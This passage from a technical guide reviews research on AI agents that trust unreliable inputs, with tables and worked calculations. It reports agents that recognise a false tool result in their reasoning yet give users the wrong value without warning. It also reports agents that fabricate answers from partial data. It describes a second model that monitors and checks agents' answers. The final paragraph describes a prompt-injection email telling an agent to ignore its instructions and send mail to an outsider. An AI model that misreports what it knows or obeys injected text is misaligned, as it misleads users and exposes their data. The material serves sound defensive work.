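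The method treats all documents equally, which can mislead a model. When asked whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore, the model first answered correctly that only importing and selling gum are illegal, but it changed its answer because several seemingly authoritative documents said otherwise.

### Rejecting true news

A model can also rely too much on its training data. In January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. When a journalist at Wired asked ChatGPT about it a few hours later, it replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search engine, also denied the capture and suggested that the user had seen misinformation. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes both answers. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* reports that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

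The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a training cutoff of September 2024, the date after which its training data contained nothing, so it had no information about the event from training. The cutoff does not explain why ChatGPT denied the event instead of looking it up. On 5 January, two days after the capture, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly.

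OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the underlying model in two days, so CJR blames the way the system decides when to search. Chatbots do not search for every question, because searching takes time and computing power. Perplexity's spokesperson said its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and may have used fewer resources to answer it. Marcus emphasises the model itself, which he considers unreliable whenever something new happens. CJR and Marcus could both be right, because a model with an old cutoff depends on search for recent news.

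ChatGPT treated a missing memory as evidence that nothing had happened. This can be reasonable for events before the training cutoff. If the training data mentioned 99 percent of all captures of presidents before that date, having no memory of a particular capture would divide the odds that it happened by 100. After the cutoff, the model has no memory of an event whether or not it happened, so the missing memory doesn't change the odds. The model should then search or say that it cannot tell.

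To apply this distinction, a model has to know its cutoff and today's date. Developers often put the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. But *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that this may change only part of a model's behaviour. To find the year the model treated as current, the researchers asked it directly and also had it continue phrases such as "In 2024 there" to see at which year it switched from "was" to "is" or "will".

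In tests across 351 years, setting a different year in the prompt changed the year the model stated 94.6 percent of the time, but changed the year implied by its verbs only 1.7 percent of the time. Without such a prompt, the year implied by the verbs was on average within ten months of the cutoff in 13 models not yet trained as assistants. Van Adrichem and colleagues show that a model can state the right date and still write as if it were an earlier year, but they did not test whether this leads models to deny recent news.

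### How to test a model with your own sources

Developers can adapt these experiments to the documents their system will handle. Results from software tools need separate tests, because they often arrive without a competing source.

1. Write scenarios in which two sources disagree, and give each source's track record. Ask which source has the better record and, in a separate conversation, which claim the evidence supports. Include some pairs with equal records.
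2. Swap the track records and change nothing else. Calculate the effect as in the binder example, and also count the changes in each direction, because opposite changes cancel out in the average.
3. Copy one report. First let the same source repeat it, then attribute the copy to someone else who passes it on, and finally replace the copy with an independent report.
4. Reverse the order of the documents without changing their dates.
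5. Run some unchanged scenarios twice to measure random variation. In Zhang and colleagues' repeat run, between 0.4 and 1.4 percent of answers changed. If the system adds source information to the prompt, also test irrelevant text of the same length.
6. Add cases with known answers. These should include polished false reports and surprising true reports about events after the training cutoff. Record how often the model accepts the false ones and how often it rejects the true ones.

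| Change | Desired effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Swap the track records | Large, unless other evidence already settles the question |
| Repeat or copy a report | Close to zero |
| Add an independent report | Clearly towards that report's claim |
| Reverse the order of the documents | Close to zero |

A few dozen scenarios can reveal an effect as large as GPT-6 Sol's, but detecting smaller effects takes more scenarios. With 300 scenarios, the 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.7's 33-point effect was 28 to 39 points.

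If swapping the track records has little effect, the developer can restate them just before the question and add a rule for weighing them. If that fails, a separate program can remove or label weak sources before the model reads them. The developer should then repeat every test, because a change that fixes one problem can cause another. Adding the rule to Qwen3.5-27B's prompt raised the effect of track records by 39 points but lowered the effect of an event's time by 12.

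## Make agents question what their tools return

An agent is a language model that calls software tools, such as a web search or a calculator, and uses the results to decide what to do next. In the tests of source track records, models had two competing claims to weigh, but a tool usually returns a single result with no track record. To check it, the agent can only compare it with what it already knows, work out the answer itself or make another call.

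### False results from three tools

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models tools whose results contained planted errors.

- **Web search.** The agents answered 418 factual questions. When a question asked for the German chancellor, the altered search results named Olaf Scholz, a former one.
- **Sub-agent.** The agents asked a second language model to summarise documents. An altered summary of the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, described it as using convolution instead of attention.
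- **Code.** The agents solved 300 arithmetic problems by running short programs. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed its sign in half of the problems.

The adoption rate is how often an agent that received the planted content repeated it in its final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions the model answers correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool.

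| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The override rate is the better measure of overreliance, because accepting a search result is reasonable when a model can't answer the question without it. All 14 models could identify Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several answered "Albert II" after reading altered search results.

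The agents did reject many implausible results. They adopted 56 percent of wrong numbers that had the right sign, but only 15 percent of those with the wrong sign. When the search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, adoption fell but still occurred in 12.6 percent of runs.

Models differed most with code. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted 5 percent of the wrong numbers and GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60 percent, although both solved more than 90 percent of the problems unaided.

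Yang and colleagues also tried four more capable models on 90 of the search questions.

| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These override rates are lower than the 56.4 percent average of the 14 models, but they are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 5 runs from 14 to 55 percent.

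Errors can also build up when a task needs several tools. In one test, six models had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. Their accuracy was above 98 percent when both tools returned correct results and 20 to 26 percent when both returned false ones.

*ToolGate* (2026) found a lower override rate for images. An agent that had judged an image correctly switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9 percent) after a tool returned a wrong result. The researchers used a model to decide which tool results were wrong, and two runs of that model disagreed on 35 percent of the calls.

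### How much of this is a mistake?

Some adoption is sensible, since a model that relied only on its memory would reject true news. As expected, adoption rose from 60 percent for facts that never change to 77 percent for fast-changing ones. But the override rate was about 54 percent even for facts that never change, although the model had no reason to think its knowledge of them was out of date.

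The prompt may explain part of the result for code, because it told the agents to use the tool to solve the problem. When the researchers presented the same wrong numbers as information from the user, the rate at which six models adopted them fell from 40.2 to 1.8 percent. These models could evidently do the arithmetic and reject a wrong number. Yang and colleagues note that the two conditions differed in other ways, such as whether the model had a tool. For search, the same change in presentation made almost no difference.

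The highest rates in the study are the weakest evidence of overreliance. When a sub-agent read a long document and reported on it, the agents adopted 94.7 percent of the planted claims, and the override rate was 91.9 percent. The questions had four possible answers, and the models got only 40 percent right without the report. A model guessing at random has a 16 percent chance of being right at least twice in three attempts, so some of the "overridden" answers were probably lucky guesses. The agents also could not read the document themselves, so they had little reason to doubt the report.

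### Agents that notice and carry on

An agent may adopt a false result because it didn't notice anything wrong, or it may notice the problem and use the result anyway. Yang and colleagues looked for signs that models had noticed in the reasoning they write before answering, but examined only runs that ended with the planted value.

With code, Qwen3-235B-Think mentioned a conflict in 96 percent of these runs and stated the correct value in 64 percent. For the smaller Qwen3-30B-Think, the figures were 88 and 73 percent. In most of these runs, then, both models had the correct value in their reasoning but still gave the user the wrong one. GPT-5.4-mini mentioned a conflict in only 4 percent, but OpenAI provides summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the full text, and a summary could leave out such a remark.

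The sample excludes runs in which the agent rejected the false result, so it cannot show how often noticing the error leads to a correct answer. Qwen3-235B-Think adopted the planted value in only 173 of 900 code runs, and it may have noticed the problem and dealt with it in many of the others.

The agents rarely told users about their doubts. Across search and code, 4.2 percent of the final answers that contained planted values included a warning. Most of the warnings came from Muse-Glimmer-30B, and without that model the share was 1.5 percent.

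Agents also ignore contradictory evidence when nobody planted the error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88 percent of those cases, no agent acted on it. This study also covers only failed runs, so it does not count errors that agents caught in time.

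### What do the probes detect?

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal activity differs after a false result. They trained a probe, the kind of classifier used in the measurement-tampering tests, to distinguish correct code results from false ones. They measured the activity just after the tool's first reply, using only runs in which the agent accepted the result. The AUROC was 0.997 for Qwen3-30B, 0.993 for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.000 for Gemma-4-31B.

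The false results may have differed from the correct ones in ways other than accuracy that a probe could pick up, so the finding doesn't necessarily mean that the models knew which results were false.

A probe could separate many of the corrupted sums from the correct ones by recognising long decimals, without any information about whether a sum is right. The numbers in the addition problems had at most three decimal places, so a correct sum has at most three as well, while a corrupted one printed in full will usually have more. For example, 2.5 plus 4.1 is 6.6, which becomes 7.5042 when multiplied by 1.137. Yang and colleagues do not report a control for this.

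The two groups also differ in the type of problem. The correct results came from all six kinds of arithmetic, but the adopted false ones came mostly from the harder kinds. When errors were no larger than a factor of two, Gemma-4-31B never adopted a false result for addition or remainders. A probe that recognised addition could therefore classify the result as correct and usually be right. This alone cannot explain the near-perfect scores, because logarithms and powers appear in both groups.

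Three changes to the test would help to settle the question:

1. Replace some correct results with false ones that have the same sign, similar size and same number of decimal places.
2. Write some correct results in an unusual format, with extra digits.
3. Include equal numbers of each kind of problem in both groups.

A probe that detects falsity should flag the false results in the ordinary format and pass the correct ones in the strange format, while a probe that detects the format would do the opposite. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends this kind of test after finding that a supposed truth probe could pass validation while tracking the answer the model had been told to give.

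Other research shows that probes can fail on data unlike their training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) explains that the make-up of the training data determines how well a probe separates the intended concept from accidental ones. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, but one scored about 0.28 on other kinds of true and false statements, much worse than guessing. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found that probes generally fail on new tasks. A probe trained on arithmetic may therefore be useless for search results, even if it detects false sums.

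Steering, which means changing a model's internal numbers while it works, offers an indirect test. Yang and colleagues calculated the average difference in internal activity between false and correct results, then added some of it as the model continued. If this difference represented "the result is false", adding it should make the model more likely to reject a false result and solve the problem itself. Qwen3-30B did this at a low steering strength: its adoption rate fell from 58 to 45 percent, and its accuracy with false results rose from 23 to 29 percent. But adding the difference lowered Gemma-4-31B's accuracy from 17 to 7 percent, and subtracting it raised accuracy to as much as 36 percent. The Gemma result is hard to explain if the difference is simply a signal of falsity, although the steering used different layers of the network from the probes.

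### Loud and quiet faults

Kraishan studied whether agents notice faulty tool results in longer tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. The experiment had 1,920 runs with six models, and most runs contained a single fault. A judge model that was not told which runs had faults assessed whether the agent had treated the tool's result as a problem.

| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
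|---|---|
| An error message (loud fault) | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value (quiet fault) | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

If agents would have reported a problem 26.8 percent of the time anyway, as the last row suggests, the wrong value accounts for only part of the 58.8 percent in the row above. Assuming the two causes are independent, the agents noticed about 44 percent of the quiet faults, or (0.588 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268).

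Agents noticed all three kinds of loud fault (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) about equally often, although the faults required different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents react to the error message and pay less attention to the content of a result. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *AgentPerturb* when they altered the descriptions agents use to learn how tools work. A false description caused no error message and reduced success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool.

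*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks with real files and databases, and introduced a fault in 2,100 runs. An answer counted as fabricated if it asserted wrong or unsupported values.

When the agents lacked permission to read a file, they fabricated an answer in 15 percent of runs and reported the failure in 78 percent. When a tool returned only part of the data, they fabricated an answer in 38 percent of runs. One agent, for example, reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it added up only the half of the rows it received. In 84 of the runs meant to return partial data, nothing was missing, so the fabrication rate among runs that did lose data is probably higher.

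To check that the data caused the fabrication, the researchers kept the point of failure the same and varied only what the tool returned. The fabrication rate was 35 percent with partial data, 20 percent with an empty result and 16 percent with a message that the data was unavailable. A tool that cannot return complete data should therefore report an error instead of returning partial data.

### Does more reasoning help?

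The studies disagree about whether reasoning helps. Kaynar and colleagues found that fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent when agents had to act without writing out their reasoning. In Yang and colleagues' tests, both sizes of Qwen adopted fewer plausible but false results from each of the three tools when they reasoned first. But when Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, the reasoning models noticed faults less often, by 9.3 percentage points. They changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points, and completed the task about equally often.

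The way Kraishan measured noticing may explain some of this. The judge saw what the agent said after the tool's reply, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it was counted as missing it. A reasoning model could leave a noticed fault unmentioned more often, because it can work through a doubt before saying anything. The comparison also involved only three pairs of models, and the difference was clearest in one of them.

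General capability doesn't guarantee that an agent will question its tools either. Larger models usually had lower adoption rates in Yang and colleagues' tests, but *When the Tool Decides* (2026) found the reverse for a tool that classifies items in a network, such as papers linked by citations. Stronger agents copied its output more completely, even though they were better able to find the answer another way.

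### When a tool is worse than none

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared having unreliable tools with having no information. They kept the agents' prompt and tools the same but varied whether the tools returned correct evidence, no evidence or misleading evidence.

| Task and model | Correct evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine several facts, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
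| The same questions, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Checking factual claims, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Arithmetic with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

The first two rows give F1 scores, which measure on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. The other rows give the percentage of correct answers.

From these figures, we can calculate how often a tool can mislead an agent before the agent is better off without it. If the tool misleads Qwen2.5-7B on a share q of the questions, the model's expected score is 44.8 × (1 − q) + 4.7 × q. This falls below 22.3, its score without evidence, once q exceeds 56 percent. For GPT-4o, the limit is only 21 percent. The stronger model answers more questions from memory, so accurate evidence raises its score less and misleading evidence lowers it more.

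The misleading text for the first two rows came from the wrong pages, and GPT-4o used almost all of the eight steps it was allowed when it received such text, so its low score may partly reflect failed searching rather than belief in false evidence. But Qwen2.5-7B also scored only 9.5 with more plausible wrong pages on the same topic. When only the first search was misleading, it scored 39.1, close to its normal result. The main danger is therefore a tool that keeps returning wrong results. These models are older, and newer ones might recover better.

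### Instructions and labels

Yang and colleagues tried three instructions on six models: compare a tool's result with your own knowledge ("Compare"), respond to a conflict with one substantially different search or calculation ("Verify"), and report any conflicting evidence to the user ("Disclose"). Each cell below gives the adoption rate for false results, followed by accuracy with correct results.

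| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% / 94.2% | 39.0% / 68.1% | 40.2% / 99.8% |
| Compare | 67.6% / 90.9% | 29.3% / 63.7% | 31.2% / 100% |
| Verify | 70.0% / 94.2% | 35.2% / 69.9% | 30.4% / 99.9% |
| Disclose | 72.0% / 93.3% | 38.0% / 66.4% | 38.6% / 99.9% |

"Verify" reduced adoption with all three tools and barely lowered accuracy. "Compare" worked better with search and the sub-agent but made agents doubt some correct results. In search, nearly all of the resulting drop in accuracy came from Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7 to 71.5 percent. Accuracy hardly changed for the other five models, so a developer should test the instruction on the model they plan to use before ruling it out.

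The test probably understates what "Verify" can do, because it gave the agents no reliable second source. Every search returned the same planted answer, and the code tool applied the same factor to every calculation for a given problem. An agent that worked out a logarithm in two ways would therefore get the same wrong number twice and might take this as confirmation. A better check would be to test the tool on something the agent already knows. If the factor were 1.3, a program that printed 1 + 1 would return 2.6.

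Reliability labels had a smaller effect. The researchers marked altered search results as having high or low reliability and told the agents to take the labels into account. On matched questions, the average adoption rate was 4.4 percentage points lower with the "low" label than with the "high" one. Without that instruction, none of the labels had a clear effect on average.

### Training and steering

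Further training achieved little. The most consistent method used pairs of answers to the same false search result and trained three models to prefer the answer that didn't adopt it. This lowered adoption of false results by one to five points. Training on examples of good answers sometimes did harm. It raised GPT-OSS-20B's adoption rate by 12 points and cut its accuracy with correct results by 11, perhaps partly because the examples came from a different model. Larger training sets might do better, since these had only a few hundred examples each.

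With high-strength steering, Qwen3-30B adopted almost no false tool results, but its accuracy when the results were correct fell from 100 to 10 percent. GPT-OSS-20B's rate of adopting false results fell from 46 to 31 percent, but the share of its runs without a usable final answer rose from 23 to 41 percent, so for this model steering mostly replaced wrong answers with no usable answer.

### A second model that checks the answer

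Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor to their agents. After an error appears, a second language model reviews each step and can send the agent advice. The monitor then checks the final answer:

1. A program checks whether the main values in the answer appear in any tool result.
2. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to state its result.
3. If the answer is a sum, average or count, a program recalculates it from the rows that the agent received.
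4. For the remaining cases, the language model checks whether the answer addresses the question that the user asked.

If a check fails, the agent can revise its answer once. An earlier version simply asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. That version rejected 118 answers, of which 39 were correct and 46 were wrong.

| Set-up | Correct | Fabricated | Fabricated when data was partial |
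|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| Agent told never to fabricate | 44.9% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Monitor without the fourth check | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% |

The monitor reduced fabrication by more than a third overall and raised the share of correct answers. Some of the improvement may come from the advice, because the monitor used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. The monitor also added about six model calls per run, and runs averaged 11 steps.

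It helped much less with partial data. In 224 of 324 such runs it never stepped in, because no error had appeared. The checks on the answer don't help either, since $32,000 is the correct sum of the rows the agent received. To catch this fault, a program needs outside information, such as the number of rows the table should have. It can compare that number with the number of rows returned before the agent sees the result, as in the batch checks described earlier.

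Rejecting a bad result helps only if the agent has something better to use. Zhang, Wan and colleagues tested a filter that ran each search twice and discarded the result if the two replies differed too much. At the highest error rate, the filter raised Qwen2.5-7B's F1 score by 5.9 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 4.8. Without any evidence, Qwen2.5-7B scored 22.3 and Llama-3.1-8B only 2.9, so Llama could rarely answer correctly once its search results were discarded. The filter caught every corrupted result in the Qwen tests, so better detection would not have increased the gain there.

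### Why a prompt helped in one study and not in another

Kraishan prompted agents to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. This made no real difference to the share of quiet faults the agents noticed, which went from 60.6 to 59.6 percent. Yet Yang and colleagues' "Verify" instruction cut adoption of false code results by about a quarter.

Kraishan counted how often agents noticed a fault, while Yang and colleagues counted how often agents repeated the false value. Many of the agents Yang and colleagues tested already noticed conflicts but did nothing about them. Telling such an agent what to do next can change its answer without making it notice more faults. Kraishan's line called for a check but specified no action if the check failed.

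The effect of the honesty instruction in Kaynar and colleagues' study fits this explanation. The instruction cut fabrication from 15 to 6 percent when agents were denied permission to read a file, which is an obvious fault. It did not reduce fabrication when agents received partial data, because an agent that believes its data is complete does not think it is fabricating anything.

The tasks also differed. An agent can check a single sum by redoing it, but midway through a long task it may have no clear expectation of what a tool should return. Kraishan points out that a short warning did help models detect silent errors in an earlier study by Sun and colleagues. Those models judged one result at a time, on request, whereas Kraishan's agents had to spot the error while carrying out a plan.

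The choice of models may matter as much as the wording. Kraishan tried the extra line on only two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5. In Yang and colleagues' code test, the "Verify" instruction lowered GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate by 29 points but left Gemma-4-31B's unchanged, so testing only Gemma would also have shown no effect.

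## Turn doubt about an input into lower confidence and a safer action

Doubt about an input is useful only if it lowers the stated confidence in the answer or changes what the system does next. An agent that notices a suspicious tool result but still repeats it to the user as fact gives the user no benefit from that doubt. To choose a suitable response, the system needs estimates of how likely its answer is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do.

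### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80 percent confidence, about 80 of them are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model falls short of this. A developer groups the answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

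ECE = sum over all groups of (answers in the group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here is the calculation for 100 answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 100 | 74 | | | **0.070** |

A model can have a low ECE without its confidence being useful. This model is right 74 percent of the time, so if it assigned 74 percent confidence to every answer, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use those scores to decide which answers to check. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, which here is the probability that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one.

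### Why calibration fails on poor inputs

Developers often calibrate a classifier by temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. With a constant of 2, the raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 in the earlier example give "dog" a probability of 74 percent instead of 94. The developer picks the constant that works best on held-out examples. If those examples are all sharp photographs, the constant corrects the model's overconfidence on sharp photographs. Blurring may cut accuracy much more than it cuts confidence, but the constant won't change to compensate.

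In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues measured this on the image classifiers of the time. They distorted test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The table shows the ECE for the median distorted test set and for the one at the 75th percentile, where calibration was worse.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
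|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| One network with temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Average of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well for mild distortions but much less well for strong ones. Averaging the predictions of ten networks, each trained from a different random start, worked better under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated under medium or strong distortion, so the extra computing capacity does not explain the result. Averaging did not help a model that predicts clicks on advertisements when the researchers replaced some of its input categories with random ones. The median expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 for one network, 0.100 for ten and 0.113 with temperature scaling.

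None of these methods lowers the model's confidence when a quiet fault leaves the input looking normal, as with the stuck thermometer.

### Language models with bad documents

Language models can state their confidence in words, and bad documents distort it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave four open-weight models questions with three passages retrieved from Wikipedia and asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 percent. Averaged over four sets of questions, the models' expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the model and the search method. They cite earlier work in which anything above 0.25 is considered unsatisfactory.

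To find the cause, the researchers gave two of the models a passage that supported the right answer and then added two more passages. When the extra passages supported a wrong answer, calibration got much worse, but average confidence stayed about the same as with the correct passage alone. When the extra passages were irrelevant, average confidence rose. The models apparently treated more text as grounds for higher confidence, whatever it contained.

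Liu and colleagues then trained the models to follow three rules: answer from memory if the passages contradict each other, ignore irrelevant passages, and answer from memory if no passage helps. The training used about 2,000 examples in which a model judged each passage before answering. On questions with planted bad passages, this training lowered the average ECE from 0.41 to 0.30. Putting the rules in the prompt lowered it to 0.35, and training on the answers and confidence figures without the reasoning left it at 0.41.

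An ECE of 0.30 is still poor. The rule about contradictions would also make a model reject true news whenever one outdated page contradicts it, because the model returns to its memory whenever documents disagree. Comparing the sources' records and dates would work better. The study tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may be better calibrated.

### Carry input quality into the answer

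A developer can correct the confidence outside the model. Suppose a model is right 95 percent of the time on sound inputs and 50 percent of the time on corrupt ones, and an input has a 20 percent chance of being corrupt. The confidence in the answer should be

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86

or 86 percent. A system that reports 95 percent has assumed that every input is sound.

A check on the input makes this figure more informative. Suppose the check has 90 percent recall and a 5 percent false alarm rate, as in the earlier base-rate example.

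| Result of the check | Share of inputs | Chance that the input is corrupt | Confidence in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 20% | 86% |
| Passed | 78% | 2.6% | 94% |
| Flagged | 22% | 82% | 58% |

The average confidence is still 86 percent, but the system can now assign higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be correct. If only 1 percent of inputs were corrupt, a flag would lower confidence just to 88 percent, because most flags would be false alarms.

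The 50 percent has to come from a test on corrupted inputs with known answers, and it depends on the kind of corruption. If an attacker chooses false inputs that the model always gets wrong, the same 20 percent chance of corruption reduces confidence to 76 percent. A developer should also avoid counting the same doubt twice. A classifier may already lower its confidence when a photograph is blurred, so deducting more for the blur could make it underconfident. The developer can avoid this by measuring accuracy separately for flagged and unflagged inputs at each level of stated confidence.

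Doubts about several inputs add up. If an answer depends on five inputs being correct, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, all five are correct only 77 percent of the time.

For numerical inputs, a system can use the sensor's known error. Valdenegro-Toro points out that a model can carry uncertainty in its inputs through to its output. Suppose a frost alarm sounds below 0 degrees, and the thermometer reads 1 degree with a standard deviation of 1 degree. A program that treats the reading as exact reports no frost. If the program instead tries many temperatures that could have produced the reading, about 16 percent of them are below zero, so it can report a 16 percent chance of frost.

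A single probability does not show whether the evidence is evenly balanced or simply missing. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) presents a network that produces a range of probabilities, where a wide range indicates that the training data was too limited for a confident prediction. This helps with unfamiliar inputs, but a wrong value that looks ordinary could still produce a narrow range.

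### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a method that gives a set of possible answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. It works with any model, even a badly calibrated one. For a guarantee of 90 percent, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on 99 examples that it did not train on and that have known answers.
2. Score each example by one minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means the model did badly.
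3. Sort the scores and take the 90th lowest as the threshold. In general, with n examples and a permitted error rate of α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new input, include every answer whose score would be at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 30 percent. For a photograph with probabilities of 55 percent for "dog", 40 percent for "fox" and 5 percent for "wolf", the set is {dog, fox}. A poor model still meets the guarantee, but its sets are larger and so less useful.

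The guarantee holds if the new example comes from the same source as the 99 others. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of being in the first 90. The set includes the right answer whenever the score falls in those first 90 places.

That argument fails when live data differs from the calibration data. If a camera lens gets dirty, the right answers tend to have worse scores than before, so the new score is more likely to fall near the end of the ranking. Suppose the sets include the right answer for 90 percent of sound inputs but only 50 percent of corrupt ones. If a fifth of live inputs are corrupt, the "90 percent" sets include the right answer only 82 percent of the time, and users can't detect the shortfall from the output.

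Adding corrupt examples to the calibration data restores the overall guarantee if they are as common there as in live use. But that guarantee is an average over all inputs. If a tenth of inputs are corrupt, prediction sets that contain the right answer for 94 percent of sound inputs and 54 percent of corrupt ones still reach 90 percent overall. A developer can guarantee 90 percent within each group by calculating separate thresholds for inputs that pass a check and inputs that fail it. This requires enough examples of both kinds, which must be renewed as conditions change. An attacker who invents a new kind of false input can still defeat this method.

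### Choose the action by its cost

A system that doubts an input has five main options. It can accept the input, measure again, fall back on a safer method or default, abstain from answering, or ask a person.

Suppose acting on a wrong input costs 1,000, and a second measurement that settles the matter costs 20. If p is the chance that the input is wrong, accepting it has an expected cost of 1,000 × p, while measuring again always costs 20. Measuring again is therefore cheaper when

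1,000 × p > 20, or p > 2 percent.

In general, the system should measure again when the chance that an input is wrong exceeds the cost of the second measurement divided by the cost of the mistake. In the example where 20 percent of inputs are corrupt, even an input that passes the check has a 2.6 percent chance of being wrong, so the system should measure again every time. If only 1 percent are corrupt, an input that passes has about a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, and the system should accept it. In that case, it should still measure flagged inputs again, even though 85 percent of flags are false alarms.

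The calculation assumes that the second measurement is conclusive. If it catches only 90 percent of wrong inputs, the threshold rises to 20 / 900, or 2.2 percent. A second reading from the same stuck sensor catches none of them, so it is never worth taking.

Sometimes no second measurement is available. Suppose falling back to the safer method carries a loss of 80 because it does a worse job, and asking a person carries a loss of 40. The person accepts every sound input but also accepts a tenth of the wrong ones.

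| Action | Expected cost | If p is 1% | If p is 10% | If p is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1,000 × p | 10 | 100 | 500 |
| Ask a person | 40 + 100 × p | 41 | 50 | 90 |
| Fall back | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Accepting an input has the lowest expected loss when the probability that it is wrong is below 4.4 percent. Asking a person is best between 4.4 and 40 percent, and falling back is best above 40 percent. A fallback must be safe on its own and must not depend on the doubtful input. For example, the redesigned MCAS switches off when its two sensors disagree.

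The value of asking depends on how carefully people review the input. If a tired reviewer missed half of the wrong inputs, one of the other two options would always be at least as good as asking. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve about 93 percent of permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. The approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, since most requests may be harmless, but the loss of attention is a reason to ask rarely and to show the reviewer exactly what is in doubt.

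Abstaining suits systems that answer questions. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and "I don't know" scores 0. Answering is worthwhile only if the probability of being right exceeds 4 / (4 + 1), or 80 percent. A system that uses only its average confidence of 86 percent will answer everything and average 0.86 − 4 × 0.14 = 0.30 points per question. If it uses the check described above, it answers when its confidence is 94 percent and abstains when it is 58 percent. It then averages 0.54 points across all questions, although it answers only 78 percent of them.

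A program outside the model should apply these rules and attach any warning, because agents that notice a false tool result seldom tell the user. The costs are often rough guesses, so it helps to check whether a different guess would change the action. For example, raising the estimated cost of the mistake from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers the threshold for measuring again from 2 to 0.2 percent.

### Restrict what untrusted data can do

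All these calculations depend on how likely an input is to be wrong, which is hard to estimate when an attacker wrote the input. A common attack on agents is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email that tells the agent to ignore its instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address.

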